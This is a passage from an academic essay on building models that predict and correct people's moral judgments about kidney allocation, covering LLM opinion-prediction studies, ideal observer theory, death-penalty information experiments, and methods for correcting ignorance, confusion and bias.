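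There is better evidence for moral opinion. Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, asked 727 people, representative of the US population by age, gender and ethnicity, to rate 144 acts from −4 (extremely immoral) to +4 (extremely moral). GPT-5's ratings correlated at 0.97 with people's averages, so it ordered the acts much as people did. But its ratings were typically off by about one point, while two random halves of the human sample differed by only 0.23 points on average.

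Dillion and colleagues also compared ways of recovering the spread of answers. One is to ask the model for its own rating 500 times and treat the results as a population. Another is to ask once what proportion of people would choose each rating, and a third is to ask for the average and the standard deviation, a measure of spread. They scored the results partly by total variation distance:

$$TV = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - q_k|$$

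Here *p* is the share of people who gave answer *k*, and *q* is the share the model predicts. A score of 0 means a perfect match, and 1 means no overlap.

In one of the kidney pairs, 52% of people chose a 30-year-old heavy drinker with past cancer over a healthy 70-year-old light drinker. A model that chooses the younger patient every time has a distance of 0.48, while one that predicts 60% will choose that patient has a distance of 0.08. This measure is useful because an accuracy test would give both models the same score, since both predict the majority choice.

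Repeated questioning was among the worst methods for every model Dillion and colleagues tested on the 144 acts. GPT-5 did best when they asked it for proportions, either alone or with the average and spread. Older or smaller models often did better with just the average and spread, and Qwen 3 32B gave usable proportions for only 81 of the acts. The models predicted fairly well which acts would divide people, but they were poor at estimating their own errors. No one in these studies asked models for proportions on the kidney pairs, so it is unknown whether the method would work there.

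The forecasts were weaker outside the United States and for individuals. On questions about family values in 32 countries, GPT-4.1's predictions correlated with national averages at 0.60, and its errors were smallest for the United States and largest for Japan. When Llama 3.3 received a person's age, sex, country, education, job status, religion and type of area, its predictions of that person's answers correlated with the real ones at only 0.28.

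Reporting the split to a committee could also influence its members. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) found in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* that seeing how divided others were, without seeing any arguments, made people change their verdict or lose confidence 15.9% of the time, compared with 5.3% otherwise.

### Beside a small fitted model

A general language model is most useful before anyone has run a survey, or when a case contains something the survey left out. For example, it can estimate how people would react to a patient who interprets for a deaf brother, and roughly how divided they would be. Researchers could use these estimates to find features worth asking about, then survey people to set the weights of those features.

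For decisions about a particular patient, the small model has advantages over a language model with greater general ability. A hospital can identify whose answers the small model learned from, whereas a chatbot's answer reflects a mix of text from unknown people and its developer's training. A surgeon who wants a model of his own judgment needs one fitted to his answers, since a description of his age, education and religion predicts them poorly. The small model's weights also show how much each feature contributed to its prediction. A language model can generate a fluent reason for choosing patient A, but that reason is also generated text and may not describe what produced the choice.

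## The requirement that judges be informed, rational and impartial

The models described so far predict what people actually say, including their mistakes. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg instead want to predict what an informed, rational and impartial judge would say. The idea of such a judge comes from ideal observer theory, which philosophers developed for the more ambitious purpose of explaining what makes a moral judgment true. Some of the theory's difficulties disappear when researchers use it only to improve on survey results, but others remain.

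### Firth's observer and Brandt's

The philosopher Roderick Firth gave the theory its best-known form in a 1952 paper, "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer". He used it to explain what moral sentences mean. According to Firth, as quoted in Ben-Moshe's *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, to apply a moral word to something is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a particular way under particular conditions. If so, two people who disagree about whether an act is wrong are making conflicting claims about the same imagined reaction, so they can't both be right.

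Campbell (2018), in *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory*, lists the qualities that Firth gave this observer:

- omniscient, knowing all the non-moral facts (an observer who already knew which acts were wrong would make the definition circular);
- omnipercipient, able to imagine those facts as vividly as if perceiving them;
- disinterested;
- dispassionate;
- consistent;
- otherwise a normal human being.

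Firth deliberately left out love and compassion. He thought they make someone a better person but not necessarily a better judge, and that their value to a judge lies in the knowledge and disinterestedness that go with them.

Richard Brandt, who debated the theory with Firth in the 1950s, required less of the observer. His observer knows the facts relevant to the case, imagines them vividly, and is impartial, calm and otherwise normal. Brandt also defended a relativist version, in which the correct reaction need not be the same for everyone. Ben-Moshe notes that Brandt used the observer mainly as a standard for checking moral judgments, and only secondarily to explain what moral words mean. The kidney project is closer to Brandt's approach than to Firth's.

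### Rawls's competent judges

Around the same time, Rawls's *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951) described judges who could actually exist. These "competent judges" need only normal intelligence and an average person's general knowledge, but they must know the facts of the case. They must also be reasonable, meaning that they follow evidence, look for reasons on both sides, stay open to changing their minds and try to allow for their own prejudices. They also need sympathetic knowledge of the interests in conflict. They should have experienced some of these interests, be able to imagine the others, and consider each as carefully as if it were their own.

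Even competent judges sometimes judge badly, so Rawls also selects among their judgments. The judge must not stand to gain or suffer from the decision, must have looked into the facts and heard everyone concerned, and must feel certain. The case must be a real conflict, preferably of a familiar kind. Competent judges must also have decided similar cases the same way at other times.

Most of the kidney data would fail these tests. The patients are imaginary, and Rawls excludes hypothetical cases. Participants also often felt unsure or disagreed with each other.

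Rawls next looks for principles that would give the same verdicts as the judges, case by case, if someone applied them consciously. He doesn't claim that the principles caused the judgments, so a perfect match would not show how the judges had decided. But the principles can correct the judges. Competent people sometimes blame someone for traits that person would have had even if they had chosen differently. When someone points out that this conflicts with a rule they accept, they often withdraw the blame. This kind of correction gives judges an argument that they can accept or reject, whereas Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg correct judgments by predicting what judges would say, without needing to give them an argument.

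### Making an act wrong, or showing that it is

An ideal observer's disapproval might make an act wrong, or it might only be evidence that the act is wrong. Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, defends constitutive theories, on which an act is right only because an ideal observer would approve of it. On the evidential reading, the observer's reaction is like a radiologist's opinion of a scan, which is a good reason to believe there is a tumour but does not cause the tumour.

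Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg need only the evidential reading, so they don't have to explain what wrongness ultimately is. People can use their model whether or not they think moral facts exist independently of anyone's reactions. The evidential reading also avoids an objection to ideal observer theory, reported by Taliaferro (2005) in *Ideal Observer Theories of Ethics*, that it makes sense to say an ideal observer got something wrong. This is a serious problem if an ideal observer's judgments define wrongness, but not if they are only evidence of it.

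Their own formulation is a little stronger. They write that, "very roughly", we are justified in believing an act wrong if and only if ideal observers would disapprove of it and of other acts of the same kind. They don't need the "only if", since someone could have other good grounds for the belief.

Those who require judges to be informed, rational and impartial still have to show that these qualities make a judge more likely to be right. Doctors can check a radiologist's opinion with a biopsy, but there is no comparable test for a judgment about who should get a kidney. Rawls offers a partial answer. He chose intelligence, knowledge and open-mindedness because they help people find things out in any kind of inquiry, and sympathetic imagination because people already believe that fair decisions require it. His argument is sensible but, as he acknowledges, it assumes that moral insight exists.

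Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg also have a defence that doesn't depend on moral truth. They compare moral judgment to language. A fluent speaker makes slips that are not part of the language she knows, and similarly, a person's corrected judgments would express that person's morality without the slips. This is a good reason for a surgeon to consult a model of his own judgments, but a weaker reason for his patients to accept the result, since they may not share his values.

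### What each quality takes for granted

Requiring judges to be informed removes errors caused by ignorance and forgetting. But no real judge can know everything, so somebody has to decide which facts are relevant. Firth made his ideal observer omniscient to avoid this choice. In his view, a fact is relevant if it would change an ideal observer's reaction, so it would be circular to define the observer as someone who knows the relevant facts.

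Brandt suggested starting with a judge who has the other qualities and counting a fact as relevant if vivid awareness of it would change the judge's reaction. Firth replied that the result depends on what else the judge knows. Suppose the judge knows that a man and a woman are not married, but not that they are engaged. Learning that the man has married someone else won't change the judge's reaction, even though the man has broken a promise. Campbell's solution is to add and remove facts in every possible order, and to count a fact as relevant if removing it ever makes a difference. Ten facts alone have more than 3.6 million possible orders, and Campbell accepts that the procedure only defines relevance and that nobody could carry it out.

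Even a workable version of the requirement would not help much with a patient's criminal record. The record's effect on a judge's reaction depends on whether the judge thinks crime should count. Telling the judge about the record removes ignorance if crime should count, but may introduce a prejudice if it should not.

Being rational removes confusion, but Campbell distinguishes several meanings of the word. A formally rational judge draws the conclusions that follow from what they know. An instrumentally rational judge prefers the most effective means to their aims. A substantively rational judge also responds to reasons that hold whatever they happen to want. Derek Parfit's example is a man who wants to avoid pain except on future Tuesdays, and so chooses agony next Tuesday over mild discomfort on Monday. His choice serves his aims, but Parfit thinks he has an overwhelming reason to choose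 the mild discomfort.

Formal and instrumental standards of rationality require few moral assumptions, but they also remove few moral errors. A judge who wants kidneys to go only to white patients could reason flawlessly about how to arrange it. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg seem to want a stronger standard. They say an ideal observer would be irrational or incoherent to disapprove of killing a bald person but approve of killing someone who differed only in having hair. Yet these reactions don't contradict each other. They look irrational because hair is irrelevant to whether killing is wrong, and that is already a moral judgment, though an easy one.

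It is harder to decide which emotions to exclude. Firth's observer is dispassionate, while Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg exclude only excessive or distorting emotion. Adam Smith, whose eighteenth-century "impartial spectator" is a precursor of the theory, thought we judge other people's feelings by whether we come to share them. A committee member who pities a patient with small children may be overlooking the other patient, or her pity may have helped her notice how much the children stand to lose. We need a view about how much the children should count before we can call her pity a distortion.

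An impartial judge shows no favouritism or prejudice, but one who must give a kidney to one of two patients has to treat them differently, so impartiality can only mean ignoring differences that don't matter. Campbell's observer cares equally about the welfare of every conscious creature, so it has to consider the welfare of a patient's children. Rawls instead proposes that the strength of a claim depends on the need that the good satisfies. For claims to food, a person's need for food is relevant and the number of letters in their surname is not. Rawls's proposal seems to favour whoever most needs the kidney, with or without children. Judges following Campbell and Rawls could both be impartial and still choose different patients.

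Favouritism is not always an error either. Campbell argues that an impartial observer could want parents to care more about their own children, because the world tends to go better when they do.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose asking people which features should not count, and treating the influence of those features as bias. This keeps researchers from imposing their own list, but a prejudiced majority will produce a prejudiced list. Ben-Moshe discusses a similar problem in Smith, who thought we learn impartiality by seeing ourselves through other people's eyes. When we realise that real onlookers are misinformed or have a stake in the matter, we imagine one who is neither misinformed nor partial. This imagined spectator can still have the prejudices of our society. Among slaveholders, considering "all concerned" might mean considering only other slaveholders. Ben-Moshe therefore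 adds a second stage, in which "all concerned" includes everyone affected by the act. Researchers who surveyed slaveholders and corrected their answers for ignorance and confusion would still not have reached that stage.

### Observers who disagree, know too much or feel too little

Two observers could have all three qualities and still disagree. This would be a problem for Firth, who defined moral words by how *any* ideal observer would react. Taliaferro has argued that there is no reason to expect such disagreement, but according to him, Thomas Carson developed a version of the theory that allows for it. Carson also considers the possibility that ideal observers would agree about some moral issues and not others.

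On the evidential reading, disagreement weakens the evidence but does not make it useless. If corrected models of 95 out of 100 people favour the same patient, a committee has learned something, though less than it would from 95 independent opinions, because people from one society may share the same blind spots. If 52 favour one patient and 48 the other, the committee gets little guidance. When equally strong claims cannot all be met, Rawls advises choosing by an "impartially arbitrary" method, such as drawing the highest card. Some survey participants who flipped a coin may have had the same idea.

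Other critics doubt that full information is possible. *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel, 1994) and *Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati, 1995) discuss what is good for a person, which some philosophers identify with what the person would want if fully informed. Rosati examines the ideal of a bird's-eye view of all the lives one could lead. As Campbell presents her argument, a person always has some particular perspective, and there is no good reason to think one privileged perspective could accurately assess experiences that belong to other perspectives. Sobel calls the full-information approach unworkable. In a passage quoted by Murphy (1999), he argues that the limits that idealisation removes help shape our capacity to value things as we do.

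In the kidney case, ten years of dialysis may feel different to someone who remembers being healthy than to someone who has been ill since childhood, and a judge who fully grasped one experience might find it harder to grasp the other. Grasping the suffering of every patient on the list might also change a judge so much that we could infer little from her verdict about what she would have said before.

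Campbell replies that an observer needs to know how much an experience affects someone's welfare, but not what it feels like. His friend hates beetroot but buys him beetroot chips, because the friend cares about him and knows he likes them. This is convincing for chips, but it is much harder to know how ten years of dialysis compares with losing a parent. Kawall replies more generally that we can predict how a bat will react without being able to echolocate, so we may be able to predict an ideal observer's reactions without sharing its point of view. He adds that ordinary people can usually get the facts that matter in everyday cases.

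Researchers on the kidney project can also give participants less than full information. They can tell participants how long people survive on dialysis without giving them an overview of every life, so Sobel's and Rosati's arguments barely apply. But the researchers then have to decide how much information is enough.

A calm and detached observer may also miss things that a more involved person would see. Kawall quotes Margaret Urban Walker, who complains that moral philosophers seldom picture the person deliberating as a close friend, a loving parent or a gifted counsellor, although such people are often well placed to learn what a situation is like for those in it. Marilyn Friedman adds that people are poor at detecting their own biases and need to talk with others who can point them out. In 1956, Richard Henson saw no reason to suppose that Firth's observer would prefer people to be happy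 rather than unhappy. Campbell points out that even a sadist might meet Firth's conditions.

One reply is to make the observer compassionate: Kawall suggests a virtuous observer, and Campbell a benevolent one. But this builds more morality into the judge, and Campbell's version leads to a form of utilitarianism, which many people reject. Kawall also replies that the theory doesn't tell anyone to deliberate like a detached onlooker. If talking to friends and counsellors is a good way to learn the facts and expose bias, it is also a good way to find out what an ideal observer would think.

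Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg have the further advantage of not having to construct a caring judge from nothing, because their models start from the answers of real people, most of whom presumably care about patients. However, a survey that describes a patient in four or five facts gives respondents little to feel compassion about, and correcting their answers for emotion might remove some of the compassion that remains.

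Finally, an ideal observer presumably disapproves for a reason. Suppose a surgeon gives a kidney to his golf partner and the observer disapproves because friendship has nothing to do with who needs a kidney. That fact seems enough to make the choice wrong, whether or not anyone disapproves. If the observer had no reason, the disapproval would be arbitrary, and it would be hard to see why the surgeon should care about it. John McDowell similarly argues that admirable things merit admiration as well as cause it.

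Campbell replies that once we have fully described the right judge, "merit" adds nothing, because what merits admiration is what that judge would admire. But this reply depends on choosing the right judge. David Enoch objects that people who hold the constitutive view have no good motive for idealising the judge except to get the answers they want. Campbell admits that his own moral views helped him choose the observer, and defends this by saying he is trying to improve our concept of moral value, not to report what people already mean by it.

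The evidential reading avoids this dispute by accepting that reasons, rather than the observers' judgments, make an act right or wrong. If ideal observers detect reasons that exist independently of them, then being well informed helps them do so, just as it helps radiologists detect disease. But a prediction of the observers' judgment is then only part of what people need, because it doesn't include the reason.

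### An advisor that keeps the user's values

Giubilini and Savulescu (2018), in *The artificial moral advisor*, propose software that idealises a person's reasoning but mostly doesn't change their values. The user enters their principles, and the program gathers information and works out what those principles imply in a particular case. Like Firth's observer, it is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, but it can give different advice to people with different principles. Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, give the example of someone who wants to become more altruistic. The program might advise them to donate most of their disposable income, which could make them reconsider their spending or how altruistic they want to be.

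A surgeon using this advisor would have to state his principles. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would instead infer his priorities from his choices, because people find it hard to say how much weight they give each consideration.

Some users will have terrible principles, so Giubilini and Savulescu add baseline rules set by moral experts, such as never advising anyone to kill or steal. Liu and colleagues object that choosing these rules means favouring some moral principles over others when people don't agree about which are right. The rules also need exceptions. A ban on racial discrimination could conflict with a user's wish to support minority-owned businesses, and a ban on violence would rule out tackling an armed attacker. Giubilini and Savulescu expect such cases to be rare, but Liu and colleagues reply that moral values conflict every day.

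Their main criticism is that the advisor assumes each person has a stable set of values. They cite psychological research suggesting that people construct their values as needed, depending on the situation and the available options. If so, people are never free of bias when they enter their "true" principles. Values can also change suddenly, for example after someone watches the video of George Floyd's murder, and the advisor might keep giving advice based on the old ones.

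Liu and colleagues regard much of this flexibility as useful. For example, people give more weight to the harm done and the person's control over it when blaming than when praising, and they pay particular attention to motives when praising. Liu and colleagues argue that blame and praise have different social functions, so an advisor that applied the same rule to both could be correcting a difference that was not a mistake.

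This criticism also applies to Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, who want to correct for the effects of order and wording. Some changes in people's answers seem to be responses to context, but others are hard to defend, such as choosing a patient for a kidney because the survey listed them first.

The criticism is most convincing against a program that records a person's principles once and uses them indefinitely. Regularly updating a model with the person's answers to new questions could keep up with some changes. Liu and colleagues think that tracking a person's priorities through every possible situation might require artificial general intelligence, but that an advisor for a single area is easier to build.

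## Estimating what better-placed judges would say

The method that Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose for correcting people's judgments comes from a dispute about the death penalty. In *Furman v. Georgia* (1972), the US Supreme Court justice Thurgood Marshall argued that Americans knew almost nothing about capital punishment, and that if they knew the facts they would find it "shocking, unjust, and unacceptable". He made an exception for people who support it as retribution, because they think murderers deserve it whatever its effects. In *Gregg v. Georgia* (1976), he stood by his conclusion that the penalty is unconstitutional. An opinion poll can't test his claim about informed Americans, because it records what people think with the knowledge they have. Researchers can test it experimentally by giving some people the facts and checking whether they change their minds.

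### Tests of Marshall's conjecture

*Public Opinion, the Death Penalty, and the Eighth Amendment* (Sarat and Vidmar, 1976) reports the first test, with 181 randomly chosen residents of Amherst, Massachusetts. *Executing the Innocent* (Clarke, Lambert and Whitt, 2001) describes the design. Participants answered questions about the death penalty, read one of four essays and gave their opinions again, all within an hour. One essay attacked the idea that executions deter crime. Another covered botched executions, the strain of years on death row, and discrimination by race and class. A third combined the two, and a control essay was on a different subject.

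Support fell after people read about the death penalty, but most of them still did not oppose it. Cox (2010), in *Assessing the Malleability of Student Death Penalty Attitudes*, adds that most of the reductions were not statistically significant. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg overstate the result when they cite this study as having confirmed Marshall's hypothesis, because opinion moved in the direction he expected but not nearly as far.

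An hour with an essay doesn't make anyone fully informed, so later researchers supplied more information. The largest effect appears in Vidmar and Dittenhoffer's *Informed Public Opinion and Death Penalty Attitudes* (1981). Canadian students read a 3,500-word essay and further material in the library, then discussed the subject in groups. The share who opposed the death penalty rose from about 33% to 71%, while opposition fell slightly in a control group. But only 39 students took part. The percentages fit an informed group of 21, which would make the change a net shift of eight students.

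Longer courses did not reliably produce larger drops in support for the death penalty. Bohm, Clark and Aveni (1991), in *Knowledge and death penalty opinion*, studied 190 students who took a death penalty class for two hours a day over four weeks, and 82 who took other courses. Support fell modestly, and most of the class still favoured the penalty. Lee, Bohm and Pazzani (2014), in *Knowledge and Death Penalty Opinion: The Marshall Hypotheses Revisited*, found that a class did not reduce support. However, *Does depth of information matter?*, a study of 168 students, found that a full semester increased opposition more than a one-week lecture did. Students choose their courses, so those in a death penalty class may differ from other students before it begins.

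Changes of opinion may also fade. Bohm and Vogel (2004), in *More than ten years after*, followed students who had taken such a class. Their support for the death penalty dropped by the end of the class, returned to its starting level two to three years later, and was slightly higher after more than ten years. Harmon, Falco and Taylor (2022), in *The Impact of Specific Knowledge on Death Penalty Opposition*, mention an exception, a class of 23 students whose opinions had not reverted after about a year.

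Cox suggests that the students in the longer study may have forgotten what they learned, stopped believing it, or had experiences that changed their minds. The explanation affects which answers a model should predict. If the students forgot the facts, their answers at the end of the class are the informed ones, but if they thought the arguments over and rejected them, the later answers are better ones to predict.

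Researchers also get different results about which facts change people's opinions. In several of the early classes, people changed their opinions mainly because of information about racial discrimination and the execution of innocent people. In Cox's experiment, students who read about wrongful convictions or racial discrimination did not change their opinions significantly, but students who read about the cost of the death penalty or discrimination against poor defendants did. Harmon and colleagues surveyed 122 students before and after a course and found that cost, deterrence and the race of the victim predicted changes in opinion, but innocence did not.

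The same fact can have opposite effects. *Examining the differential effects of information about the death penalty* (Watamura, Ioku and Mukai, 2023) reports four experiments with Japanese supporters of the death penalty. A shortened version of Sarat and Vidmar's essay on deterrence had no effect. A story about a man who spent nine years in custody after a false arrest lowered support. Reading that 4.1% of murder convictions are false lowered support in the third experiment but raised it in the fourth. In the fourth, estimated support among people who favoured the penalty for reasons other than retribution was 60% without a figure and 75% with the 4.1% figure.

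Watamura and colleagues suggest that participants in the fourth experiment resisted because they felt someone was trying to change their minds. This doesn't explain why participants in the third experiment did not resist. If the suggestion is right, though, some people's answers after they received a fact were a reaction to being told it, and it would be a mistake to treat those answers as better informed.

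How much a fact changes someone's view should also depend on why they hold it. Marshall expected supporters of retribution to ignore evidence, but Clarke and colleagues point out that nobody deserves to die for a murder they did not commit, so evidence about innocent people should matter to these supporters too. In their small pilot study, most participants became somewhat less supportive of the death penalty after reading such evidence, though few changed their minds dramatically. Results conflict on whether retributive supporters are harder to persuade. Bohm, Clark and Aveni found that knowledge had little effect on people whose support rested on retribution, while *Can Information Change Public Opinion?* found them no more resistant than anyone else.

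People who count heavy drinking against a kidney patient also have different reasons for doing so. One person may think the drinker's new kidney is more likely to fail, and figures on transplant survival could change her mind. Another may think the drinker brought the disease on himself, and would need to know what caused it. A survey that supplies only survival figures would not give the second person that information.

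### From informed answers to informed weights

The death penalty studies measured overall opinions, but a kidney model requires estimates of how information changes the weight of each feature, because the same fact can reverse one choice between patients and leave another unchanged. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose giving participants different amounts of information: none, some, a moderate amount or a lot. They also suggest testing how much participants already know, but this is weaker evidence because people who know a lot about transplants may be nurses or patients' relatives, and their answers may differ for that reason. Assigning the information at random makes the groups alike on average in everything else.

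Researchers can then fit one logistic model to both groups:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}, \qquad z = \sum_k (\beta_k + \gamma_k t)(a_k - b_k)$$

Here *a* and *b* are the two patients' values for feature *k*, and *t* is 1 for participants who received the information and 0 for the rest. *β* is the feature's weight without the information, and *γ* is how much the information changes that weight. To predict an informed judgment, researchers set *t* to 1, even for someone who never saw the information.

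The numbers in this example are invented. Patient A would gain 10 more years of life than patient B but drank 4 more drinks a day. Some participants learn that the drinking neither caused A's disease nor threatens the new kidney, and their weight for each drink shrinks from −0.40 to −0.05. Their weight for each year of life stays at 0.06.

| Participants | Years of life | Drinks | Total | Chance of choosing A |
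|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed | 10 × 0.06 = 0.60 | 4 × −0.40 = −1.60 | −1.00 | 27% |
| Informed | 10 × 0.06 = 0.60 | 4 × −0.05 = −0.20 | 0.40 | 60% |

The prediction switches to A once the weight for a drink is closer to zero than −0.15, because four drinks then count for less than ten years. Researchers may therefore know which patient informed people would favour without knowing the exact weight. But if the data allow any weight from −0.20 to 0.10, the chance of choosing A could be from 45% to 73%, so researchers can't tell which patient the majority would choose.

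An experiment of this kind estimates the average change across a group. The surgeon woken at 3 a.m. wants to know what he would think, and adding the average change to his own weights assumes that he would react as the average participant did. Researchers could instead question him, inform him, question him again and fit the model directly to his informed answers. This is more reliable, but it works only for facts that somebody has already explained to him.

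### Hiding what should not count

Researchers can start to correct for bias by hiding the features that people say should not count, such as race. However, participants may still guess a patient's race from their postcode. A model can also learn the bias from a surgeon's past decisions. If race influenced those decisions, postcode may help to predict them even though race is missing from the data.

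In another invented example, 80% of Black patients and 20% of white patients live in one postcode area, and a model subtracts 0.5 from the total of anyone who lives there. The model has no information about race, but it lowers Black patients' totals by 0.4 on average and white patients' by 0.1.

Nobody can discover this gap without knowing the patients' race. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg therefore accept that the system as a whole needs data on race, even though it keeps that data out of its decisions. They would compare the chances of a Black patient and a white patient, "other features being equal", and then correct the model for any difference. But postcode can't be one of the features held equal, because the model treats patients from the same postcode alike and the gap would disappear.

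Waiting time is a harder case. Most people think it should count, but Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg note that some patients are diagnosed earlier because they have better doctors. If race affects who has better doctors, a model that rewards waiting will favour white patients. An analyst who compares only patients who have waited equally long treats that advantage as fair, while one who lets waiting time vary counts it as bias. The data can show the size of the gap under each comparison, but choosing one requires a moral judgment.

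Researchers might also try to correct bias by telling people about it. In an influential study by Peffley and Hurwitz, this seemed to backfire. White Americans became more supportive of the death penalty when they learned that it disproportionately affects African Americans. *Revisiting white backlash*, by Butler, Nyhan and colleagues, reports two studies, one with a nationally representative sample, that did not find this effect. A model adjusted to fit the first study's result would have corrected for a reaction that may not exist.

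### Choosing without knowing who you are

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg compare hiding a patient's race to a "veil of ignorance". But behind the veil that Rawls made famous, people choose rules for society without knowing their own place in it, so they can't tilt the rules in their own favour. In a kidney survey, this would mean asking participants to choose as if they might turn out to be either patient.

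Huang, Greene and Bazerman tested this kind of reasoning in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good* (2019), which reports seven experiments with 6,261 participants. Some participants first considered what they would want if they did not know which of the affected people they would be, then judged an ordinary version of the same dilemma. They favoured the option with the greater total benefit more often than other participants did. The cases included a medical dilemma, a policy for driverless cars, and a real donation to one of two charities.

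The exercise may remove self-interest, but it also changes the question. Suppose a kidney would give patient A 15 more years and patient B 5. A person with an even chance of being either patient can expect 7.5 extra years if A gets the kidney and 2.5 if B does, so even a completely selfish person would choose A. That calculation leaves out waiting time, even if B has waited eight years and A has waited one.

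A person can think B's long wait has earned him the kidney without being partial to B. If researchers treated only the answers given behind the veil as impartial, they would be overruling that person's judgment on the basis of one theory of impartiality. The veil is more useful as a check on people who have something at stake, such as a surgeon choosing between his own patient and a stranger.

### Too many facts at once

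People may also choose badly because they can't keep track of the facts. To detect this, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest showing participants pairs of patients who differ in three, six or nine features, or showing many patients at once. Suppose the patients' drinking has a large effect on someone's choices when the patients differ in nine features but hardly any when they differ in three. She may have felt overwhelmed and seized on a fact that was easy to judge. The model could then use her answers to the simpler questions to predict what she would say if she were less confused.

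The two philosophers admit that a sensible response to context can look the same. In their example, many people consider a patient's five or ten children a reason to give that patient the kidney, but the children may count for less, or not at all, if the patient was convicted of child abuse. Adding criminal records to the descriptions would then change the weight for dependents because participants understood the cases better. Going back to the weights from the shorter descriptions would discard that understanding.

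Researchers could separate the two explanations by adding irrelevant facts that are the same for both patients. If the weight given to dependents still changes, confusion is the more likely cause. Researchers could also ask participants why they answered differently, although people do not always know.

They should also look at all the weights together, since the weights in a logistic model depend on how consistently someone answers as well as on what they care about. In the invented example, uninformed participants had weights of 0.06 per year and −0.40 per drink, so one drink mattered as much as about 6.7 years of life. If tiredness made their answers less consistent and halved both weights, that ratio would stay the same, but the chance of choosing A would rise from 27% to 38% even though their priorities hadn't changed. A long briefing in an information experiment could have this effect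 if it left people tired. A change in the ratio between two weights is therefore better evidence of a change in priorities than a change in one weight.

More time to think might reduce confusion too, but slow judgments are expensive to collect. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) wanted to train a model on many quick answers and a few slow ones so that it could predict the slow ones. They collected 25,174 judgments from more than 800 people, who made rough numerical estimates or assessed whether political statements were true. They concluded that their dataset had serious limitations and that testing the idea would require a better one.

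Those questions at least had answers that people could get closer to by thinking longer. People who spend an hour deciding which of two patients should get a kidney may become more certain without agreeing more with each other, and some may reach a worse answer. Schaich Borg's "moral GPS", which users train while they are calm, would not need to predict slow judgments from quick ones, but it was still in development when she described it.

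### Testing predictions about judges who do not exist

Researchers test an ordinary model by comparing its predictions with new answers from people, but they cannot test the fully corrected model this way because no perfectly informed, rational and impartial judge exists to give the answers. A model could predict real people's choices 90% of the time and still be wrong about what those people would say under better conditions.

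Some of the steps can be tested, however. In the invented example, researchers could predict that 60% of informed people will choose patient A, then give the information to new participants and count how many choose A. If only 40% of a large group did, the estimated effect of the information would be wrong. If about 60% did, researchers would know they can predict the choices of people who have received those particular facts, but they would still be guessing about people who knew everything relevant.

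Another test is to ask people whether they accept the correction. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg say that an informed judgment is better, or at least closer to a person's real values, if the new information is relevant and the person sees it as relevant. This would exclude answers that changed only out of irritation. But the person judging the correction is as fallible as before, and a prejudiced person may refuse to see that a fact is relevant.

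Whoever chooses the information can also influence the result. Kennedy-Kollar and Mandery (2010), in *Testing the Marshall Hypothesis and its Antithesis*, gave 187 students information either for or against the death penalty. Opposition fell among initial opponents, while initial supporters did not change significantly. Someone who saw only this experiment might conclude that informed Americans would support the death penalty, the reverse of Marshall's view. According to Cox, in several of the classes whose results seemed to support Marshall, the instructor had told students at the start that he opposed the penalty, though he also presented the other side.

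A kidney study would face the same problem. Participants might give a patient's drinking less weight after a briefing on how addiction develops and more weight after one on how transplants fail, even if both briefings were entirely accurate. Researchers could ask people who disagree about drinking to write the briefing together, or test several briefings and report how much the predictions vary. If participants favor patient A after one fair briefing and patient B after another, there is no single informed judgment for the model to predict.

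The corrections may also interfere with one another. Giving people more facts informs them but may also confuse them. Hiding a postcode conceals a sign of race, but it may also conceal that a patient lives hours from the nearest dialysis centre. Cox's experiment gives some reason to doubt that separate effects add up. Among its 362 students, the groups who read only about the death penalty's cost or only about its discrimination against the poor changed their views significantly, but the group who read about all five problems did not. The differences between groups were small enough to be chance, so the result doesn't prove that the facts interfered with each other. Researchers would have to test the corrections in combination to find out, which takes eight groups of participants for just three corrections, each present or absent.

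Researchers have carried out most of the 2021 proposal's seven steps, from asking which features should count to fitting a model to each person. But the kidney models of Freedman, McElfresh, Keswani, Cousins and their colleagues predict the answers people actually gave. Those studies did not give information to randomly chosen participants to estimate new weights, vary the number of features to correct for confusion, or use data on race to remove indirect bias.

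The evidence from other subjects supports trying the corrections one at a time. The correction for information would be practical to try first, because researchers could take a survey that already asks about drinking, write a second version that explains what the drinking did to the patient, and give it to a new group of people to check the prediction.

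## When a model's output counts as a reason

Suppose a hospital's model ranks a patient lower for a kidney because of his past drinking, so the kidney goes to another patient. The hospital tells him this, and he asks why. He may want to know what caused the model's prediction, why the people whose answers it learned from judged as they did, or what makes the decision right. Correcting the model for ignorance, confusion and bias would improve the prediction but would not settle which of these explanations the hospital can give him.

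An explanation describes what caused something, while a justification gives reasons for thinking it was right or fair. If a surgeon gives a donated kidney to his golf partner, their friendship may fully explain the choice, but it doesn't justify it.

A fitted weight explains the model's prediction. In Freedman and colleagues' model, heavy drinking before diagnosis multiplies a patient's score by 0.132. If two patients differ only in that one drank heavily and the other drank little, the model predicts that about 12% of people will choose the heavy drinker. If both drank little, it predicts 50%. The weight fully explains how drinking affects this prediction. It is only evidence of what influenced the survey participants' choices, because models that work differently can fit the same choices. It also doesn't show whether the participants were right to count heavy drinking against a patient.

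### One weight, two reasons

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg argue that a model's weights can reveal "not only that but why" a person makes a judgment when the features match the person's own reasons, as they do "at least sometimes". In their example, one patient's old age can be someone's reason for choosing a younger patient.

Past drinking is a harder case, because people may count it against a patient either because they worry the new kidney won't survive or because they blame him for drinking. The patient could answer the worry about survival with evidence, such as ten years of sobriety and good test results. He would have to answer the blame by arguing that he was not at fault, or that hospitals shouldn't allocate kidneys according to fault. Even if he agreed with all the facts, he might accept the concern about survival but reject blame as a reason to count his drinking against him.

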